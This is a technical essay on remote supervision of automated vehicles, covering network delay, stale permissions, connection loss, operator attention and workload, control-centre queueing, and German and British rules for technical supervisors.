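At 10 km/h, the vehicle travels 2.8 m of its 4.8 m stopping distance while the operator reacts and only 0.7 m during the network delay, so reducing an ordinary delay further would shorten the distance only slightly. A four-second spike triples the stopping distance. An operator is therefore better off with a connection whose delay is always 0.5 s than with one whose delay is usually 0.1 s but occasionally 4 s.

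In remote driving, the delay also affects every steering correction. In the narrow gap from the earlier example, the van has 0.35 m on each side and must keep 0.25 m free. Suppose it is 3° off course at 11 km/h and the delay is 0.5 s. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the van drifts another 8 cm towards the wall before a correction can take effect. That uses up most of the 10 cm to spare, and the van also takes up more width when it is at an angle.

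Network delay causes much less trouble when the vehicle does the steering. In *Trajectory Guidance*, the vehicle follows a preset path, so delayed video does not make it weave. The operator still has to stop the vehicle in an emergency, and delay matters as much for that task as it does when the operator steers.

### Experiments with delayed control

Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues drew attention to network delay in remote driving in their 2019 paper, *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters*. In the same year, Neumeier and Facchi proposed routing remotely driven vehicles only through areas with a good enough network, and adjusting their speed to the network's performance.

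*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which people steered a mobile robot under six delay conditions. The published statistics imply ten participants. They drove more slowly as the delay increased, and the first statistically significant drop in speed came between 200 and 300 ms. Their accuracy fell too, so slowing down only partly compensated for the delay.

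The robot experiment gives some support to a low speed limit for remote driving, since people chose to slow down. But it can't establish what that limit should be for a van, which is heavier, turns differently and shares the road with people who may not expect it to drive very slowly.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) tested an automatic controller instead of a human operator. The controller used delayed video to keep a simulated car in its lane, with 30 runs for each of six delay conditions. In the baseline condition, the delay was about 62 ms for video and 8 to 10 ms for commands. Three conditions added delay only to the video, and the car strayed further from its path as the delay grew. Two others added delay to both the video and the commands, which made the car less stable and ended more runs early. Performance got worse faster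 than the delay increased.

The controller behaved identically every time, so the delay probably caused the difference. But the controller did not slow down, stop or anticipate bends, as a person can. The experiment shows how delay can destabilise steering, but it is weak evidence of how much delay would make a trained operator lose control.

Engineers often quote two thresholds for delay, 100 ms and 500 ms. Fezeu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people could generally steer when the video delay was below 100 ms, but found it almost impossible above 500 ms. Provost and colleagues cite the same two numbers, but from a 2002 paper about multiplayer computer games. They also cite a 2007 article on remotely operated robots that recommended a maximum of 170 ms. Fezeu and colleagues count only the delay on the way to the operator, so their 500 ms is not directly comparable to the 500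 ms measured in Luxembourg, which includes the steering.

These thresholds are useful as warnings, but a safe delay also depends on the vehicle's speed, the width of the road and what the operator has to do. A delay of half a second may be acceptable for a vehicle moving at walking pace on an empty shoulder, but probably not at a busy junction.

### Permissions that arrive too late

Suppose the van has stopped for the person with the ball. The person walks away, and the operator sees an empty road, thinks for five seconds and selects full automated driving. With half a second of technical delay, the permission is based on a scene 5.5 s old. Somebody walking at 1.5 m/s could cover about 8 m in that time and be in front of the van again.

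The operator accounts for most of that time, so a faster network would not solve the problem. However, the problem can get much worse if the network fails. The Luxembourg prototype sends its commands over TCP, a protocol that resends lost data until it arrives. After a gap in coverage, the prototype could deliver an old permission to a vehicle whose surroundings have since changed.

The first remedy is for the vehicle to time-stamp each picture and for the operator's command to return the stamp of the picture that was on the screen. When the command arrives, the vehicle can calculate the picture's age using its own clock. Stamping only the button press would miss the worst case, in which the operator has just responded to a frozen picture. Testouri and colleagues use a similar exchange in the opposite direction, with the car returning each command's time stamp, but they use it to measure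 delay, not to reject old commands.

A permission should also expire. If the vehicle accepts a command at time *t* that is based on a picture from time *s*, the rule is

*t* − *s* ≤ *Δ*

where *Δ* is the oldest acceptable picture. A limit of two seconds would force the operator to look again immediately before pressing the button. On an empty industrial estate it could be longer. The limit should apply only to commands that let the vehicle move. A late command to stop is usually still worth obeying.

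Each permission should be valid for only one stop. Otherwise, a van might set off, stop again for a different child, and then drive on when a duplicate of the first permission arrives. Numbering the stops would prevent this, because the van could ignore any permission with the wrong number.

The last remedy is a fresh check on board just before the vehicle moves. *Trajectory Guidance* splits this check between the vehicle and the operator. The vehicle first checks whether the proposed path is feasible and safe. The operator then looks at the scene again and approves the path, or rejects it if the traffic has changed. The second look matters because planning a path took 21 s on average in the team's tests. But the operator still sees a delayed picture, so the vehicle should repeat its check after the approval arrives.

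For the Clausthal van, that check should use the safe zone for the speed the van is about to reach, not the much shorter zone for a stationary van. The lidar still can't detect a child hidden behind a parked car, and checking the permission's age won't reveal the child either.

### What the Clausthal proof loses without its assumption

The Clausthal engineers claimed that the vehicle stays in a safe state while responsibility passes between the ADS and the operator, provided that delays are negligible. Part of the proof still holds on a real network. The vehicle's software is always in one defined mode, and it needs a request from the operator to leave an emergency stop. A slow network does not change either property, because both concern what happens inside the vehicle.

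By the time a delayed command arrives, the operator may no longer want it carried out. For example, they may have noticed a cyclist and changed their mind while the command was in transit. The state machine would still release the van, because its rules allow it.

The operator can also be wrong about the current mode. After selecting remote driving, the operator may start steering before the vehicle has changed modes, or assume that the ADS is still driving when it is not. A confirmation from the vehicle helps, but the network can lose that message too. If any message may get lost, no exchange of messages can make both sides certain that they agree, which computer scientists call the two generals problem. It is safest for the vehicle to remain ready to stop itself and to accept remote driving only while fresh commands keep arriving.

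The assumption also covers delays on board the vehicle. If the lidar data is 0.1 s old and a van is travelling at 20 km/h, mode control overestimates the distance to the obstacle by more than half a metre. Designers can allow for this by lengthening the zone, but they need to know the longest delay, because using the average would leave the zone too short in some cases.

A stronger proof would include time, for example by showing that the vehicle never accepts a permission based on a picture older than *Δ*. It would still have to assume how far people can move during *Δ*. If *Δ* is 2 s, someone who is 3 m outside the zone in the picture and walking at 1.5 m/s could be at its edge when the van sets off, and someone running could be well inside it.

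### When the connection fails during the move

If the connection fails during limited automated driving, the ADS can still steer and the cage can still brake, but nobody is watching for hazards outside the smaller zone. If it fails during remote driving, nobody is steering either. Many designs stop the vehicle in both cases.

The vehicle first has to recognise that the connection has failed. In the tests in *Trajectory Guidance*, it started an automatic stop after a detection threshold of 80 ms. At 5 km/h, roughly the speed of those tests, it would travel about 11 cm in that time. The tests used a private network at a test track. On a public network, such a short threshold could cause false alarms, since some exchanges in Luxembourg took more than 70 ms longer than average. A longer threshold would prevent these, but for each extra second the vehicle would travel another 2.8 m without supervision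 at 10 km/h, or 8.3 m at 30 km/h.

The vehicle in *Trajectory Guidance* prepares for a failure by calculating a new stopping manoeuvre, with its own path and speed, at every step along the operator's path. It can therefore brake along the planned curve instead of going straight on. *Trajectory Guidance* showed that this works when the connection fails, but it had not yet been tested with moving traffic.

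An older approach, the "free corridor", keeps enough road clear in front of a remotely driven vehicle for it to brake if it loses the connection. The Clausthal van's clear zone does much the same, but neither protects the vehicle from behind.

In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line to a standstill. They used about 186,000 starting scenes based on real traffic and varied how hard the vehicle braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. Any substantial immediate braking led to high collision rates in city traffic, and even braking as gently as a human driver did not solve the problem.

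If a vehicle and the one behind it brake equally hard from 50 km/h, and the driver behind needs one second to react, the gap between them must be at least 14 m to avoid a collision. At 10 km/h, less than 3 m is enough. The simulation is therefore a strong argument against stopping a vehicle at normal traffic speeds, but a weaker one against stopping a van that is moving slowly past a bin.

In limited automated driving, if the van has already passed most of the bin and the cage reports a free zone, the van may do better to finish the last two metres and then stop than to stop immediately. The operator would have to approve this in advance, and the van would need to restore its full margin as soon as there was room. If the van is still at the start of the narrow gap, it should stop immediately.

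### A second stop in a worse place

The first stop often leaves the vehicle somewhere awkward but accessible. A van stopped in front of the bin blocks the lane, but someone can walk up to it from every side. If it loses its connection halfway through the gap, it may be impossible to open its doors. On a motorway, a car that was safe on the shoulder may lose its connection on the way to the exit and stop in a live lane.

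The earlier comparison between staying and moving should include this possibility. Let *q* be the chance that the connection fails and strands the vehicle, and *h*″ the chance per minute of a collision where it then stands. The other symbols keep their meaning: *h* and *h*′ are the collision chances per minute at the start and the destination, *T* is the wait for recovery, and *m* is the risk of the move itself. Moving is better when

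*m* < (*h* − *h*′)*T* − *q*(*h*″ − *h*′)*T*

With the invented figures from before, driving to the exit lowers the collision risk for a car on the shoulder by only 0.03 percentage points. If a lost connection left the car in a live lane for 30 minutes, its collision risk there would be 3%. A 1% chance of such a failure therefore cancels the benefit, even if the drive is otherwise harmless. For a car already standing in a live lane, the same 1% hardly affects the decision, because staying there is already so dangerous.

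An operator will seldom know *q*, but it is not always tiny. In each of two recordings of about 7.5 minutes, Fezeu and colleagues found a cluster of switches between base stations that caused severe delays. A control centre could map the places where this happens and advise operators not to start a move just before one.

Mapping reduces the number of connection failures. To deal with the failures that still occur, Brettin and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that remote operation be permitted only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) without a connection. They argue that no manufacturer can guarantee the connection, because it depends on phone masts and other users' traffic.

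In one example, the ADS can drive on a motorway at 80 km/h in dry weather. A remote operator may take over in rain, because the vehicle also has a system that can bring it to a suitable stop then. Neither the ADS nor the remote operator may drive in snow. An authority could approve the vehicle for that road in summer but might refuse in winter.

The vehicle must also detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions, so that it can return control to the ADS or stop while it still has a reliable way of stopping. Otherwise, a lost connection leaves it in what Brettin and colleagues call an undefined state, in which no system on board has a tested response. A poor connection need not require an immediate stop, since the operator may be able to continue at a lower speed.

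A vehicle that brakes without considering its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) by their standard. The British Standards Institution's guide BSI Flex 1886 similarly calls for enough self-driving ability on board to complete an MRM when the connection fails. It warns that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. The Clausthal emergency stop, which ignores traffic behind, may be good enough at 11 km/h in a quiet street but would not meet the rule on a motorway.

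The main objection is cost. Brettin and colleagues accept that a system able to find a suitable place to stop without human help is itself a Level 4 system, even though companies often use remote operation to avoid some of the difficulty of building one. A backup that relies on lidar would be useless in the car with the broken lidar, so the manufacturer would have to give the backup other sensors or accept that an operator cannot move the car after that fault.

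## Operator attention, understanding and workload

When an automated van makes an emergency stop, the remote operator has to work out why it stopped before they can choose a driving mode. They may have spent the last few minutes helping a van in another district, and they first see the street after the van has stopped. A driver who braked for a bin would already have been watching the street and might remember a child on the pavement a few metres back.

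The operator lacks what psychologists call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Here that could mean seeing the bin and a cyclist behind the van, realising that the bin caused the stop, and expecting the cyclist to overtake just as the van sets off. An operator who does the first two but doesn't anticipate the cyclist can still release the van at a bad moment.

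### What the operator has to find out

| What the operator needs to know | Where the answer usually comes from | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Map and camera pictures | The vehicle is standing on tram tracks or just past a bend |
| Cause of the stop | The vehicle's own message | The vehicle has detected "an object" but cannot tell what it is |
| Surroundings | Cameras and lidar drawing | A siren, or a person hidden from every camera |
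| Vehicle health | Self-check | The check relies on the sensor that has failed |
| Passengers | Intercom or interior camera | Somebody has opened a door or is getting out |

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier interface research, including a study in which Graf and Hussmann collected 80 information requirements from 18 interviews. A second round of interviews, with people from industry, reduced these to 20, including a view all round the vehicle, its position, its faults and the local traffic rules. Tener and Lanir's work on remote driving led to a simpler recommendation to make the reason for the call prominent.

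Showing operators everything at once can overwhelm them. Kettwich and colleagues built a workstation for public transport control centres with six monitors, a keyboard, a mouse and a touchscreen. The people who tried it found it suitable overall, but some of their suggestions were about the overwhelming amount of information.

A ten-second replay of the approach would be a useful addition to the Clausthal screen, since it could show the operator a child the van passed just before it stopped. The delay hardly matters when the van has stopped in front of a bin, but it is a serious drawback when the van is in a motorway lane.

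### How long it takes to understand a scene

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about 7 s to regain situation awareness. A remote operator probably needs longer than those drivers, who were sitting in the car, because the operator has never seen the street before and can't feel or hear the vehicle.

Seven seconds matter little when the van is stationary on a quiet street, but much more in limited automated driving. At 11 km/h the van covers about 21 m in that time, so an operator who turns to another van could still be catching up after the first has left the gap.

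Newcastle University (2024) reported that distraction and multitasking made remote drivers respond significantly more slowly and make worse decisions. Shuo Li, who led the study, noted that disengaged drivers took longer to be ready to drive. This is a good reason not to treat operators as available just because they are at a desk.

Extra camera views can worsen situation awareness. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) developed questions to test what people had understood from driving videos about the surroundings, possible hazards, the vehicle's own movements and other road users. She then tested whether adding a rear view or sound helped. People showed worse situation awareness when they had the rear view.

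This finding is a problem for the car in the motorway lane, where the main danger comes from behind, but it doesn't mean operators should do without a rear camera. Her participants were answering questions about a driving scene, and a second picture may have distracted them from the first. An operator deciding whether a stationary car can pull out has a specific reason to look back. A sensible compromise would be to enlarge the rear picture when the vehicle is standing in traffic or about to change lanes, and keep it small otherwise.

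Mutzenich also compared showing 360° videos in a headset and on a screen. People responded faster and more accurately with the headset in a task that required a choice. A headset might therefore help someone who is driving one vehicle, but it is less obviously suitable for an operator who must also read the vehicle's status, consult a map and talk to a passenger.

According to an article from Royal Holloway, designers must weigh the benefit of any extra information against the workload it adds. The Clausthal group could do this for each part of its screen by removing that part and measuring whether operators choose worse driving modes.

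### Making one decision and watching for hours

Choosing a mode for a stopped vehicle takes a minute or two, while watching a fleet can go on for hours with little to do. An operator may be good at one task and poor at the other, so evidence about one does not establish how well people will do the other.

A single wrong decision can be dangerous even if the operator is wide awake. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Waymo robotaxi that drove through a red light in January 2024 because a remote operator had given it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the robotaxi. Koopman does not establish why the operator gave the command, so blaming tiredness or haste would be a guess.

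The most useful experiment on sustained watching is *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell. They had 24 people monitor three to nine simulated vehicles in a suburban environment modelled on Coventry. The participants only had to notice when a vehicle might need help and pass it to a separate operator. Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People could manage nine for a short time without a significant drop in performance.

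Operators with only three vehicles tended to micromanage, misjudging ordinary stops and handing over vehicles that didn't need help. Giving each operator fewer vehicles is therefore not always the cautious choice, at least when the operator's only task is to watch the vehicles.

The experiment provides little evidence about vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention when hardly anything happens. Each trial lasted 15 minutes, and each vehicle produced a situation designed to tempt the participant to intervene about once every 10 minutes. A participant watching five vehicles would have faced seven or eight of these situations per trial, as well as many shorter stops. A real operator might wait hours for one. The result of five to seven vehicles, though good evidence for a busy 15 minutes, is therefore weak evidence for the end of a night shift.

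One proposed remedy for wandering attention is to alert operators by touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored a ground vehicle and a drone for hazards with visual signals, touch signals or both. Touch signals, with or without visual ones, improved situation awareness compared with visual signals alone and did not add workload.

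The participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire. Someone can feel well informed and still miss a child behind a bin, so the result is better evidence of how the interface felt than of how many hazards people would notice. A vibrating wristband also helps only if the vehicle has detected something to signal.

Giving operators less to watch is the surest way to reduce the vigilance problem. The Clausthal cage already calls the operator when a van stops, so nobody has to spot the van among many video images. Limited automated driving would require sustained vigilance only if the van used it for several kilometres.

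### Pressure to get the vehicle moving

A stopped van attracts attention, and drivers behind it may sound their horns. The operator may also have another call waiting. Even without these pressures, people seem to find it hard to leave a vehicle stationary.

Bogg and Birrell (2026) analysed this tendency in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, using data from their monitoring experiment. Each vehicle appeared on a shared 50-inch screen with a forward camera picture, a text message explaining any stop and a timer showing how long the stop had lasted. A coloured border showed the vehicle's own assessment, with green meaning it was moving, amber that it had stopped but probably only briefly, and red that it might not be able to continue.

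The border normally turned amber once a vehicle had been stationary for 10 s. The researchers left this change out of the last event for one vehicle in each trial. People then intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not, and both increases were statistically significant. The researchers had expected people to miss more vehicles that needed help.

Bogg and Birrell explain this partly by action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. They suggest that an unfinished event also creates tension, which the operator can relieve by intervening. People were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, with a correlation of 0.83.

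Stops for passengers getting in or out accounted for 54% of all unnecessary interventions. These stops lasted 45 s on average, and the participants couldn't see how far along the passengers were. One said they began to suspect a malfunction as time passed without news. Several suggested an interior camera or further messages about the passengers.

The result is less surprising given that the researchers had told participants an amber border meant the stop was probably temporary, which gave those who saw amber a reason to wait. The researchers had intended the border as a warning that a vehicle might be stuck.

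The missing alert also always came in a vehicle's last event, so the experiment cannot fully separate its effect from the effect of time spent on the task. Intervening only meant passing the vehicle to someone else. People may be more careful with a button that sends a van past a bin, or less careful if angry drivers are queuing behind it, but the experiment did not test that kind of pressure.

Explaining why a vehicle is waiting probably reduces needless action, but the amber border also reduced interventions in situations where the researchers expected people to step in. A reassuring message can therefore keep an operator from helping a vehicle that is stuck. Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is unsure. Sending no message is risky, because silence could also mean that the connection has failed. A message such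 as "Stopped, cause unknown" would give the operator more information.

For the van in front of the bin, the screen could offer "leave stopped" as an option. The operator would select it, give a reason and set a time to check again. This would partly satisfy the urge to act while keeping the van stopped. The control centre should also avoid judging operators by how quickly they clear stops, because that would reward the error it wants to prevent. Both proposals follow from the experiment's findings but still need testing.

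### Accepting what the vehicle proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion without checking it properly. The participants in Coventry usually acted in line with the vehicles' requests, helping 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and leaving it alone 94% of the time when it did not.

These figures do not prove that they were biased, because people should follow a correct message. To measure bias, researchers would have to send wrong messages and count how many people acted on them. Bogg and Birrell included stops where a vehicle stayed put after the light had turned green or gave no reason for stopping, but they do not report separately how well people judged those cases.

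Operators are more tempted to approve the vehicle's proposals without checking them as the vehicle improves. If an operator handled 20 cases an hour and the vehicle proposed the right action in 99% of them, a wrong proposal would come up about once every five hours. An operator who approved everything without looking would seem almost perfect and clear cases faster than a careful colleague.

The current Clausthal design limits this problem because the cage doesn't propose a mode, though an operator may still trust a "free" safe zone on the screen too much. The risk would be greater if the van could request limited automated driving without stopping, because the operator would have only a few seconds to decide and approving would keep the van moving.

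As a safeguard, the software could ask the operator what the obstacle is before showing the van's suggestion. An operator who has to choose between "object", "person" and "can't tell" must look at the picture. The software could then block limited automated driving unless the answer was "object". During training, instructors could also insert wrong suggestions and tell operators afterwards which ones they had accepted. Neither measure would detect a person whom nobody can see, and an operator under pressure could learn to click "object" every time.

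### Several vehicles calling at once

Colley and colleagues tested how people cope when several vehicles need help at the same time. Their 23 participants guided between one and four simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks and had 120 s to resolve all the requests. They used three methods: drawing a trajectory with the mouse, setting waypoints, and choosing from paths the system suggested. The vehicles avoided collisions and controlled their own speed.

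| Method | Workload (20-point scale) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested path | 6.1 | 82 |
| Setting waypoints | 8.0 | 65 |
| Drawing a trajectory | 9.7 | 58 |

Operators' average workload score rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. They also left more requests unfinished and kept stopped vehicles waiting longer. The extra requests hampered trajectory drawing most, because each vehicle needed repeated input while the others waited.

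Participants clearly preferred to choose a suggested path. This supports the findings of Brecht and colleagues' study, in which eight experts rated the same approach highly for a blocked lane. The experiment compared ways of entering a path, so it doesn't show that people would reject a bad one. Choosing a suggested path is the easiest method to use, but it may also be the most prone to automation bias.

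Eye tracking showed that people paid very little attention to the list of requests. In a real control centre, the vehicle at the bottom of that list might be the one in a motorway lane, so the software should sort requests by danger and announce urgent ones by sound or touch. It should make these announcements sparingly, because participants in the Coventry research found clear, timely messages helpful but too many distracting. Coventry University suggests audio or voice alerts as an alternative.

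The main finding of the roadworks experiment is that a person who is comfortable with one vehicle can be overloaded when four request help at the same time. The participants were 18 to 28 years old, had no experience of remote control and played video games for an average of about 13 hours a week. Professionals might do better with practice, but the experiment left out network delay, which would make the task harder.

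Dividing the work between roles might help. Schrank and Kettwich, as summarised by Colley and colleagues, propose that one person keep track of all incidents while others drive individual vehicles remotely and others manage a fleet. The coordinator could then notice a new call while the others were busy. Schrank and Kettwich presented this as a first conceptual step, so it still needs testing. Each transfer also adds work, because the person who receives the vehicle has to understand the scene from the beginning.

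### How one supervised van changes the fleet ratio

An operator who supervises a van in limited automated driving can't also watch six other vehicles and expect to stop the van promptly. During the manoeuvre, the ratio is therefore one operator to one vehicle, regardless of the ratio at other times.

If one person monitors five vehicles and one of them needs the limited mode, somebody else must either supervise that vehicle or watch the other four. In their experiment, Bogg and Birrell gave each call to a separate operator. At their rate of one tempting situation per vehicle every 10 minutes, five vehicles would produce 30 an hour. If the monitor passed on every one and each took 2 minutes, the second operator would be busy for the whole hour, so five vehicles would fully occupy two people. Real vehicles should need help much less often, but the calculation shows that the number of vehicles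 one person can watch does not determine how many two people can run.

One operator can serve many more vehicles if they call for help when they need it and nobody watches them between calls. The number of vehicles per operator then depends on how often they call. Ten operators who can together handle 200 calls an hour could serve 2,000 vehicles if each called once every 10 hours, but only 200 if each called every hour. A reported ratio of one operator for every 200 vehicles therefore indicates little about workload without the call rate and the time each case takes.

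Colley and colleagues also mention Hashimoto and colleagues' question of how many extra operators a control centre needs while one is taking over a vehicle. Averages only partly answer it, because several vehicles may request help at the same time.

### A queue with ten operators

Suppose a control centre has 10 operators and each case takes 2 minutes on average. Each operator can handle 30 cases an hour, so the centre's capacity is 300. Because calls arrive irregularly and operators cannot use idle time in a lull to handle a later rush, even 299 calls an hour could still strain the centre.

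Engineers use a formula called Erlang C to estimate the waiting time. If *λ* is the number of calls per hour, *μ* the number one operator can handle per hour and *c* the number of operators, then *a* = *λ*/*μ* is the average number of operators the calls keep busy. The chance that a call has to wait is

*C* = *B* / (1 − (*a*/*c*)(1 − *B*))

where *B* = (*a*^*c*/*c*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^*c*/*c*!). The average wait, counting calls that somebody answers immediately, is

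*W* = *C* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

At 200 calls an hour, *a* is 6.67 and *C* is about 0.17. The average wait is 0.17 divided by 100 per hour, or about 6 s. Most callers do not wait, and the rest wait 36 s on average.

| Calls per hour | Share of operators' time in use | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 17% | 6 s |
| 250 | 83% | 49% | 35 s |
| 280 | 93% | 77% | 2.3 min |
| 800 | Over capacity | Nearly certain once the queue forms | Keeps growing |

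An increase from 200 to 280 calls makes the average wait more than 20 times as long. The wait stays short because operators are idle for a third of the time, which a manager may mistake for overstaffing.

If 800 calls arrive an hour and the centre can clear 300, the backlog grows by 500 an hour. After half an hour, 250 vehicles are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 50 minutes even if no more calls arrive. If calls then return to 200 an hour, the operators can reduce the backlog by only 100 an hour and need two and a half hours to clear it.

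The formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that case lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that any free operator can take any call. It also assumes that callers wait in order and never give up. The 6 s figure is the long-run average under these conditions. It excludes the time an operator needs to understand the scene, which is part of the 2 minutes.

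Long periods of supervision can overload the centre even on an ordinary day. Suppose one call in ten requires the operator to watch a van through 2 km of roadworks at 11 km/h. That adds about 11 minutes to the usual 2 and raises the average time per call to 3.1 minutes. The centre can then handle only about 194 calls an hour, so at 200 calls an hour the backlog would grow. By contrast, passing a bin adds perhaps 10 s to a call and hardly affects the queue. A distance limit, which the Clausthal mode lacks, would therefore help keep the workload manageable for the staff as well as protect safety.

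The formula assumes that calls are independent, but a single cause can stop many vehicles at once, such as a flood, a faulty software update or a power cut that puts traffic lights out, as in San Francisco. If 100 vehicles call 10 operators at the same moment and every case takes exactly 2 minutes, the average wait is 9 minutes and the last vehicles wait 18, even if nobody else calls during the rest of the hour. For 100 calls spread randomly over the hour, the formula would predict almost no waiting.

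Each case may also take longer, because operators have to cope with unfamiliar scenes and one stopped vehicle may block another. If the average rises from 2 to 4 minutes, capacity halves to 150 cases an hour. Releasing vehicles in the order they called would make little sense if the first to call is stuck behind the third.

More staff would help, but keeping up with 800 calls an hour would take at least 27 operators, and most would have little to do on a normal day. A coordinator could instead deal first with vehicles in dangerous positions and leave those parked safely until later. Operators should still check each junction before releasing a vehicle into it. A single decision for every vehicle stopped at a dark traffic light would shorten the queue immediately, but any mistake in it would affect them all.

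### Training, shifts and workload in BSI Flex 1887

The main British guidance on these matters is BSI Flex 1887, *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles*, published by the British Standards Institution (BSI). The second version (2025) covers operators who monitor, assist or drive vehicles from elsewhere. It advises organisations on selecting and training operators, assessing and maintaining their competence, designing workstations and managing the staff who use them. Decisions about shifts and workload fall mainly under staff management.

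Researchers at Coventry University, including Bogg and Birrell, were technical authors for the first version of the guide. According to the university (2024), the guide calls for companies to choose qualified people, train them adequately and have effective ways to maintain their performance. It also covers how a company coordinates its operators. Companies would therefore have to keep operators competent after their initial training, which seems right because an operator who passed a course last year may never have dealt with a lidar failure in a motorway lane.

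BSI says the guide currently covers development testing and advanced trials in preparation for early deployment, so a company that uses it for a large commercial fleet is going beyond its scope. Because the document is guidance, the company also has to justify its own shift lengths and vehicle numbers, and it can't do so by citing the figure of five vehicles from an experiment with 15-minute trials.

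Managers could measure performance during normal work by inserting simulated stops at quiet times and comparing how quickly and accurately operators respond in their first hour and their sixth. If performance drops after two hours, operators could change tasks or take a break before then. The company should repeat the test after changing the interface or the number of vehicles, since either could alter the result. For limited automated driving, it should also check whether operators still watch the van after a hundred uneventful passes.

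Public trials show how much workload could change. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) starts from a test vehicle with two people on board, a safety driver and a test assistant, who together watch the road and the vehicle's displays. If one person instead monitored five vehicles remotely, each person would have ten times as many vehicles to look after. Britain's code of practice for trials allowed a company to remove the safety driver if a remote operator could have the same level of oversight, but Kalaiyarasan and colleagues found it unclear how a company might demonstrate this.

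## Legal authority and responsibility

Whether an operator may put a van into limited automated driving on a public road depends on the law, the software and the staff. The law determines who may end a stop, what they must check first and whether the vehicle may reject the operator's command. Germany has detailed rules on all three points, and the Clausthal van would have to comply with them in regular service.

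Most of these rules are in two texts on Gesetze im Internet, the German justice ministry's law website, both last amended in May 2026. Sections 1d to 1l of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the Road Traffic Act, cover vehicles that can drive without a driver in an approved area. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV, is the ordinance with the technical and staffing details. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and another authority, usually at state level, approves the area.

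### How a stop ends in Germany

The Act defines the technical supervisor as a person who can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres. It also defines a minimal risk condition (MRC) more strictly than SAE International does. The Act requires the vehicle to stand in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on, whereas SAE International also accepts a stop in the vehicle's current path.

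If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop, suggest possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. For example, if a lorry is unloading beside a solid white line, the vehicle can propose crossing the line and wait for permission. For other problems that the automated driving system (ADS) can't solve alone, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle then carries out itself. The bin is probably one of these problems, since driving past it need not break any rule.

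The supervisor has the power to authorise manoeuvres, and must authorise a suitable one once the vehicle signals that it needs one, provided that the data let them assess the situation and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic. A supervisor who can't see enough to assess the situation has no duty to authorise a manoeuvre, even if the stopped vehicle is holding up other drivers.

Before the stop ends, the ordinance also requires the supervisor to investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and to record the result. This suits the narrow road better than a rule that the cause must be gone, because the supervisor can record that the van stopped for a stationary bin and has room to pass it.

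A vehicle without a steering wheel and pedals may leave its MRC only if the supervisor initiates this, which is essentially the Clausthal rule. The vehicle must then check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and return to its MRC. The ADS makes the final decision, based on the traffic around the vehicle at that moment.

The Clausthal papers do not specify what happens if the operator requests full automated driving while a person is still in the safe zone, but German law requires the vehicle to reject the request. The dependability cage can't distinguish people from objects, so the rest of the ADS would have to meet this requirement. The ordinance separately requires the vehicle to recognise people, animals and things and predict their movements.

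A supervisor must have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, as well as training from the manufacturer and a suitable driving licence. With the keeper's consent, the supervisor may delegate work to assistants with three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, so someone other than the named supervisor may press the button. Assistants must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated faults.

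### Stops caused by a defect

The rules are much stricter if a defect caused the stop. The supervisor must then take over driving manually until the defect is permanently repaired. Under the ordinance, the driver must be in or near the vehicle, not in a control centre. At walking pace, they may use a remote control from up to 6 m away, and at higher speeds they must drive from a seat in the vehicle.

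A car with ordinary controls must not reactivate its ADS while equipment that it needs is impaired. This rules out some of the options for the car with the broken lidar in the motorway lane. One of them is the slow mode in which the ADS pulls over with its remaining sensors, which seemed best on engineering grounds.

The German ordinance requires an emergency driving function that takes a defective vehicle to its minimal risk condition (MRC) at walking pace with its hazard lights on. In Germany, a defective vehicle should therefore move to the shoulder during the minimal risk manoeuvre. If its degraded driving mode is available only after the stop, nobody may be able to use it lawfully.

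If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, somebody must remove it from the road immediately, and the supervisor can investigate afterwards using stored data. This exception also lifts the duty to drive manually. The ordinance doesn't specify how to move the vehicle, but its wording suggests transporting it away, so it only weakly supports letting a faulty ADS try again.

### Whether somebody has to watch continuously

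Accounts of German law differ on whether someone must monitor the vehicle permanently, probably because the answer depends on whether it is in regular service or on trial. Under the Act, a vehicle in regular service must be able to drive without permanent monitoring. In a trial, a technical supervisor must monitor it permanently and be on site. The ordinance lists several rules from which the KBA may exempt trials, but this requirement is not among them. A public-road trial of PLUTO with only a distant operator would not meet it.

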